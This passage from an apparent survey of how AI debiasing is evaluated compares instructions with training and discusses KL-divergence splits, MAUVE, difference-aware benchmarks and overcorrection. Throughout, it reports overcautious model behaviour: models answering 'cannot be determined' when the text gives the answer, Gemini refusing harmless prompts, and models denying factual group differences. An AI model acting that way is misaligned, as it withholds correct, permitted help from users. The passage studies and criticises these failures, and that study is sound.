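|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 83.5 |
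| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 91.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.3 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 58.8 | 85.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 80.8 | 44.5 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 83.1 |

Instructions reduced bias more than training did on every model and both tests. In a separate comparison of five sizes of Qwen 2.5, instructions worked better on larger models, while the effect of training stayed about the same. The task vector was usually the strongest training method on BBQ, but it severely damaged general ability. Llama 3.1's accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 94% to 60%. Fine-tuning and DPO barely changed general ability, but they reduced bias less.

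However, Xu and colleagues checked general ability only for the training methods. They also left out BBQ's informative questions, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score 100. Yang, Zhan and colleagues had found this kind of evasion in Mistral. Some of the advantage of instructions may therefore come from evasion, which this test rewards.

The training methods were also at a disadvantage. Most of them trained models to continue StereoSet's contexts with anti-stereotypical sentences, but the models were then tested on questions in a different format. The instructions addressed bias directly during the test. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, where training and test came from the same benchmark, training performed better.

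A fair comparison of training and debiasing during generation would start from the same model and give both kinds of method the same examples, whether for training, computing a steering direction or prompting. It would test them on different questions, including some about biases the methods didn't target and some where "unknown" is the wrong answer. It would also have the models generate text with the same decoding settings and score that text separately for bias and fluency.

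A fair comparison would also have to match the methods' strength. The length of training effectively sets its strength, since Liu and colleagues found that the stereotype score kept falling as DPO continued, eventually below 50. One could stop each method at the same remaining bias, then compare how much fluency, knowledge and fairness to other groups it has lost. The comparison should also include compute, since training mostly uses it once, while revising answers or drawing extra drafts uses more for every request.

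None of these studies meets all of these conditions, nor do the comparisons of steering with fine-tuning by Siddique and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues. BiasFreeBench already holds the models and test questions fixed, so adding BBQ's informative questions and running the ability tests on the prompted models would close two of its largest gaps without any new training.

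## When is a departure from the original distribution a harm?

Any debiasing method that works has to change the output distribution, so a large KL divergence from the original model is not a harm in itself. Whether a change does harm depends on what the output should have looked like, which many bias tests don't specify.

### Four possible references

One could compare a debiased model's output with the original model's output, human-written text, the facts about the world, or an ideal of equal treatment. Debiasing can bring the output closer to some of these references and move it further from others. Suppose a model writes short stories about engineers, and 5% of its engineers are women. The share is 10% in comparable stories by human authors, 20% in the country's workforce, and 50% under an ideal of equal representation. A debiasing method that raises the model's share to 30% brings it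 closer to the workforce and the ideal, but further from the original model and the human-written stories.

| Reference | Share of women | Distance before debiasing | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 0 points | 25 points | Worse |
| Human stories | 10% | 5 points | 20 points | Worse |
| Workforce | 20% | 15 points | 10 points | Better |
| Equal representation | 50% | 45 points | 20 points | Better |

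Equal treatment could also mean describing male and female engineers as equally competent, in which case the share of women doesn't matter.

Most of the usual measures are based on a particular reference. KL divergence compares the debiased model with the original, while perplexity on Wikipedia text measures how well the model predicts human writing. StereoSet's ideal score of 50 represents an equal preference for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical associations. Some tests compare the occupations a model assigns to people with real employment rates.

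A departure can be judged against the original model, human text, real-world facts or an ideal, but none of these works in every case. The original model is available for every prompt, but its biases are the reason for intervening. Human text contains many of the same stereotypes, because the model learned them from it. Facts vary by country and year, and no statistic determines the sex of a single character in a story. Ideals depend on values that people dispute.

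Sometimes the prompt determines whether a departure from the original distribution is a harm. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) divides bias tests into descriptive, normative and correlation tests. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests concern what should happen, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests, such as continuing "The woman worked as", don't specify which of the two the output should reflect. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed in the paper are correlation tests, as are many of the prompts in the founding experiments on GPT-2. A gap between groups on such prompts is worth investigating, but calling it an error requires a reference that the prompt doesn't supply.

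### Intended and collateral change

Once researchers have decided which properties a method should change, they can separate that change from everything else. Let z be a text's labels for group and property, such as "about group B, negative". The chain rule for KL divergence gives

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p(z) ‖ p₀(z)) + Σ_z p(z) KL(p(x | z) ‖ p₀(x | z))

The first term measures how far the shares of the labels have moved, which is the intended change. The second measures the collateral change, which is how much the texts differ from original texts with the same labels.

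In the earlier example, a model writes equally often about groups A and B, and 20% of its texts about A and 40% of its texts about B are negative. A debiasing method lowers B's rate to 20%, which makes the first term 0.05 nats. Suppose that half of the non-negative texts about each group originally contained specific details and half were generic. After debiasing, 90% of the non-negative texts about B are generic, while those about A are unchanged. The shift from 50% to 90% is a divergence of 0.37 nats. Non-negative texts about B make up 40% of the output, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.15 nats.

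About three quarters of the total change is therefore collateral. A test of negativity would show no gap between the groups, even though the texts about B have become much less informative.

The first term doesn't show whether the intended change went in the right direction. Raising B's negative rate from 40% to about 61% would have given the same value as lowering it to 20%. The term also includes erasure. In the earlier example where exact conditioning cut mentions of group A from 50% to 10%, the whole 0.69 nats is in the first term. Applying the chain rule again separates the change in group shares from the change in bias within each group, and writing less about group A accounts for 0.37 nats, slightly more than half.

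The second term can't show whether the collateral change was bad, because the term would also increase if generic texts became more specific. What counts as collateral change depends on the labels. If they don't include dialect, the loss of a dialect counts along with harmless changes in wording. Classifier errors can also move some of the change from one term to the other. Someone still has to read the texts to find out what changed.

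For methods that alter next-word probabilities, the split is fairly easy to estimate. The total is the average of ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over texts sampled from the debiased model. Subtracting the first term, which requires only label counts, leaves the rest. Doing this separately for each group would show whether one group's texts changed more than another's. None of the debiasing experiments described so far reports this split.

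### Why perplexity is a poor substitute

Those experiments mostly report perplexity, which doesn't measure distance from the original model. No model could be closer to the original than the original itself, but a debiased model can have lower perplexity than the original, as happened with UDDIA and, in LIDAO's tests, with DExperts.

Human writing is not as predictable as it could be. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares the perplexity of generated text with that of human text under the same scoring model. By that standard, a debiased model should match the human value. A lower value is also a departure from human writing and might indicate bland or repetitive text.

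The result also depends on which kinds of text the scoring model assigns low probability. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on matched white-aligned English. Suppose a model's texts are equally long, and a fifth of them are in African-American English with a perplexity of 90, while the rest have a perplexity of 30. The overall perplexity is then 37, because the calculation averages logarithms. A method that stopped the model from writing in the dialect would lower perplexity to 30, which would look like an improvement in fluency in a results table.

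### What could replace it

Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which generated text can differ from human text. The model may often generate text that people hardly ever write, such as endless repetitions, or it may fail to generate text that people do write. If P is the distribution of human text and Q that of the model's text, KL(Q ‖ P) measures the first error and KL(P ‖ Q) the second. Debiasing can cause the first error by producing malformed sentences and the second by removing a dialect from the model's output.

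Neither divergence is practical by itself. Suppose half of the human texts about a group describe everyday life and half describe hardship, and a debiased model writes only about everyday life. Then KL(Q ‖ P) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite because the model assigns zero probability to half of the human texts. It would be infinite even if the model assigned zero probability to only one text in a thousand.

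Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. In an even mixture, 75% of the texts are about everyday life, and the two errors become KL(Q ‖ R) = 0.29 nats and KL(P ‖ R) = 0.14 nats. MAUVE repeats this for all values of λ between 0 and 1, rescales the results into a curve, and reports the area under it. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

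MAUVE works with samples because nobody can list the probability of every possible text. A language model such as GPT-2 turns each text into a vector, an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters, and MAUVE compares how often human and generated texts fall into each cluster. Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on GPT-2 and Grover, a model that writes news articles, using 5,000 generated texts per task. They found that it matched human judgments better than earlier measures did.

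The main alternatives to perplexity detect different problems:

| Measure | What it examines | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | Clusters of generated and reference texts | Unnatural text and missing kinds of text | The loss of a small group's texts, or differences within a cluster |
| Held-out perplexity | How well the debiased model predicts human text | Human text that the model has become unlikely to write | Bad text that the model writes often |
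| Diversity measures | How much generated texts resemble one another | Repetition across outputs | Nonsense, which can be very varied |
| Human judgment | Single texts or pairs of texts | Awkward, irrelevant or unhelpful text | Texts that the model no longer writes |

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text that it did not see in training. Xu and colleagues used it to test detoxified models on tweets. Perplexity becomes infinite if a mask assigns zero probability to any word in the test text. It also requires a probability for each next word, which beam search and best-of-n selection don't define. Diversity measures don't need these probabilities. Self-BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that each generated text shares with the others, but a model that produced random words would score very well on it.

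Human readers are the best judges of whether a text makes sense, but they can't tell what the model never writes, and neither can a judge model that rates one text at a time. An older method, HUSE, therefore combines human ratings with the model's probabilities for the text. This is expensive, and Pillutla and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to apply HUSE when a decoding rule gives some texts zero probability.

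MAUVE seems the most useful addition, but debiasing studies would have to change how they use it. With human text as the reference, a method could score worse for removing a stereotype that human authors share. But the reference texts don't have to be human-written. A researcher could compare texts from the debiased model with texts from the original model that have the same group and property labels. This would estimate collateral change even for best-of-n, and running it separately for each group would make the loss of a small group's texts easier to notice.

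### Questions on which groups should be treated differently

These measures all compare distributions of text. Wang and colleagues tested for a more specific harm, in which debiasing makes a model ignore real or relevant differences between groups. A model that ignored all group differences could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed.

One set of eight benchmarks has 2,000 questions in each. Half of the questions in each benchmark call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them the same. Four benchmarks are descriptive and cover religious populations, occupations, American law and grounds for asylum. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the right answer is Reform Jews. The other four benchmarks are normative and cover affirmative action, cultural appropriation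 and, in two benchmarks, whether an insult or assumption does more harm to one group than to another.

Two scores summarise the answers. Let a be the number of correct answers to the n questions that call for a distinction, and w the number of other questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. Then

DiffAware = a / n and CtxtAware = a / (a + w)

DiffAware measures how often the model recognises a difference that matters, and CtxtAware measures how often it is correct when it draws a distinction. Random guessing scores one third on both.

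Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of 1,000 other questions. An instruction to be fair reduces these numbers to 300 and 50. DiffAware halves from 0.60 to 0.30, but CtxtAware rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and a conventional test made up only of the second kind of question would show accuracy rising from 80% to 95%.

Wang and colleagues ran the benchmarks on ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on existing tests, with scores of at least 0.95 where 1 is ideal, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

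They then tried four debiasing instructions from earlier work on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. On the asylum questions, some instructions had the opposite effect, possibly because the models treated denying asylum to both groups as more biased than choosing one.

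The largest drops were on the normative questions, where the "correct" answers are open to dispute. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for instance, could see a lower score on that benchmark as an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick benchmarks whose values they share. The drops on descriptive questions were smaller but are better evidence of harm, because those answers became factually wrong.

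The wording of the instructions explains part of the effect. One tells the model that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic and asks it to answer as if the question had not mentioned any. No one could follow that instruction and also answer a question about which religious group faces persecution. The other three are much vaguer. One of these asks only for an answer that is unbiased and "does not rely on stereotypes", which is close to what a developer might write.

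Instructions that encouraged the models to recognise group differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, so the models also drew distinctions where they shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single instruction is unlikely to teach a model when to treat groups differently. The benchmarks are multiple-choice and mostly reflect American law and Western norms, so the results may not carry over to other countries or to open-ended writing.

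### Overcorrection

Overcorrection means moving past the reference, so it also depends on the choice of reference. In the engineer example, a share of 30% exceeds the share in the workforce but is still below equal representation. BBQ's informative questions are a clearer case because the passage states the answer. A negative bias score on these questions means the model's answers lean away from stereotypes even when the passage supports the stereotyped answer.

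Most recent Claude models have slightly negative scores. Anthropic describes BBQ as a test both of reliance on stereotypes and of overcorrection "to avoid the appearance of bias". These are results for informative questions from its system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 71.2% | 0.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 82.2% | −2.21% |
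| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 88.7% | −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 88.1% | −0.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 72.1% | −1.37% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 84.5% | −1.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 72.4% | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 89.9% | −0.91% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the model's negative bias score on BBQ to its answering "cannot be determined" slightly more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. If all of its errors were of this kind, a score of −0.91% would correspond to about 89.1% accuracy when the right answer confirms a stereotype and 90.7% when it contradicts one. The overcorrection is therefore small, and some of it could be chance, because BBQ contains around 175 variants of each stereotype and their results are not independent.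 Anthropic doesn't identify what in the models' training causes it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that almost all of the model's wrong answers to informative questions were "cannot be determined", and that the model wrongly named the stereotyped person in only 51 of nearly 30,000 cases. On ambiguous questions, all these models have slightly positive scores, so there is no sign of overcorrection there. Anthropic tested the newer models without a system prompt, so the results reflect training and are not evidence about inference-time debiasing.

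Google's image generator produced the best-known case of overcorrection. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people after critics complained that it showed historical figures as the wrong race (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). The company said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model's weights, its instructions or something else, so the case shows that a correction for diversity can be applied too broadly, but not which methods are prone to this.

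Later chatbots made similar mistakes. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini for actors who could play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. Its suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch. This is a single conversation, and they don't report what Gemini suggested without that instruction.

### Deliberate distortion and worse service

One view is that debiasing is meant to distort the distribution. If a model completes "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute" far more often than it does "The man worked as", preserving its distribution preserves that bias. Matching human text doesn't help much either, because the model learned the association from human text. On this view, penalising a method for its total KL divergence from the original model, or for a lower MAUVE score against human text, partly penalises it for removing bias. A developer may also want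 a model to depart from real-world proportions, for example by showing children a higher share of women engineers than the workforce has.

The opposing position is that scores can become equal while the service gets worse. The model may now treat every group badly, as when a method levels down by making negative texts about the better-off group more common. Or the model may avoid the question. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the bias score on ambiguous questions improved to 0.52%, from 1.41% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But accuracy on informative questions fell from 88.1% to 72.4%, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the drop to the model answering "cannot be determined" when the passage gave the answer. This would poorly serve someone using the model to summarise a witness statement, whichever group the witness belonged to.

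The two positions are mostly compatible. The first is about the properties a method is meant to change, and it gives no reason to accept vaguer answers, broken sentences or a lost dialect. The second is mostly about side effects like these. Because nobody intended them, the original model is usually a sensible reference for judging them, but an evaluation shouldn't penalize a method for repairing text that was already bad.

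The reference for the targeted property remains in dispute. Factual questions should have factual answers, even when these match a stereotype. An ideal of equal treatment is better suited to decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, though people disagree about what that ideal requires. Open-ended writing is the hardest case, because the prompt often leaves the choice open and a debiasing method then makes it for the user.

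When the prompt doesn't determine the answer, the model can sometimes leave the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". A translation system that always picked "he" would reproduce a stereotype, and one that picked each pronoun half the time would often get the person's gender wrong. Google Translate gives both translations, and Wang and colleagues cite this as an example for other tasks with such prompts to follow.
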